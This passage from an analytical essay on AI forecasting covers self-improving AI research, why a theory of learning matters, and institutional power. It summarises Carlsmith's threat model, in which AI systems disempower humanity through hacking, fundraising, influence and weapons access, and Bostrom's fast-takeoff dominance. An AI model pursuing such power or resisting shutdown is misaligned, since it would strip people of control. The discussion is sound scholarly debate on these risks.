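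Other signs suggest that the feedback is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers did 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. It also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. None of these figures measures how much faster the resulting models improved, because a company that writes code faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

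Forecasts about AI research can seem more contradictory than they are. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. A 2025 study by METR asked about the chance that one broad measure of AI progress would grow three times as fast by 2029. Experts put it at 20% and expert forecasters at 8%. Clark's forecast is compatible with these lower ones because an AI system might build its successor no faster than people would have.

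Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that improve algorithms from the broader ones that the economy needs. AI could improve rapidly at software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but slowly at managing a hospital. The acceleration could also stop because there is little left to improve. If software already uses half of a chip's capacity, further work can at most double its efficiency.

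### What a theory of learning would add

Extrapolating from these data can support short-range forecasts about similar tasks, as long as the companies keep increasing their spending. The data give good reason to expect models to complete longer software tasks next year than this year, but much weaker reason to expect them to run a company in 2030, because running a company requires abilities the tests don't measure and the trend would have to continue well beyond the existing data.

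A theory of learning could help researchers predict the limits of what LLMs can learn. Bacteria in a dish may double every hour, and the first few counts look the same whether there is enough food for a thousand of them or a billion. A biologist who knows how much food there is can predict roughly when the growth will stop. Researchers have no similar way to predict how capable better training could make an LLM.

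A theory of learning could also help us estimate how quickly machines might improve. Suppose C is a model's capability, A the quality of its algorithms and T the computing power used to train it. The usual assumption is that C = A × T. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative, in which C is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. Let A and T both be 10, so that C is 100 under either formula. If machines then improve the algorithms until A is 1,000, while T stays at 10, C rises to 10,000 under the first formula but stays at 100 under the second. Past algorithmic improvements have mostly helped the largest training runs, which suggests that the usual formula is wrong. A theory that explained this pattern would let us determine whether better algorithms alone could produce an intelligence explosion, or whether more data centres would have to be built first.

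The third gap is that researchers can't yet predict transfer, which is when practice at one skill improves another. Chalmers's argument requires the self-amplifying capacity to correlate with other capacities, and in a narrow acceleration it doesn't. A theory that predicted when practice at programming improves negotiation, for example, would let researchers estimate which other abilities would improve along with skill at AI research. At present they have to train a model and test it.

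### Institutions and access

Even the best possible theory of learning would not cover who gives machines access to what. A company that lets an AI system approve its payments gives the system more power without improving the model. If enough companies, banks and armies gave AI systems similar authority, machines could come to control a great deal without an intelligence explosion. How much of that power the machines really held would depend on whether people could take it back. If the owner can switch a system off and does so when it disobeys, most of the power belongs to the owner.

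Thorstad discusses Joe Carlsmith's argument that AI systems could disempower humanity with fairly ordinary abilities, such as hacking, raising money, influencing people and gaining access to weapons. Thorstad replies that nobody has shown in enough detail how these abilities would lead to a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, and that even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of causing one. It is reasonable to demand this of someone who predicts extinction, but the demand is too strict as a test of power, because a machine or its owner could have more control over events than everyone else without destroying anybody.

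The speed of progress also affects who has power, because power depends on what rivals can do. If capability doubles every four months, a company with a one-year lead is 8 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the company is 4,096 times as capable. Bostrom argues that a fast enough intelligence explosion could let a single project dominate the world before anyone else caught up. Slower growth would give rivals, governments and the public more time to respond.

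How people and governments would respond is a political question. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to at least 20 American data-centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Governments might also slow the research deliberately. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, most thought the United States would not try to prevent machines more intelligent than people, for fear that another country would build them first. A treaty with inspections might ease that fear, but whether governments would sign one and keep to it doesn't depend on how machines learn.
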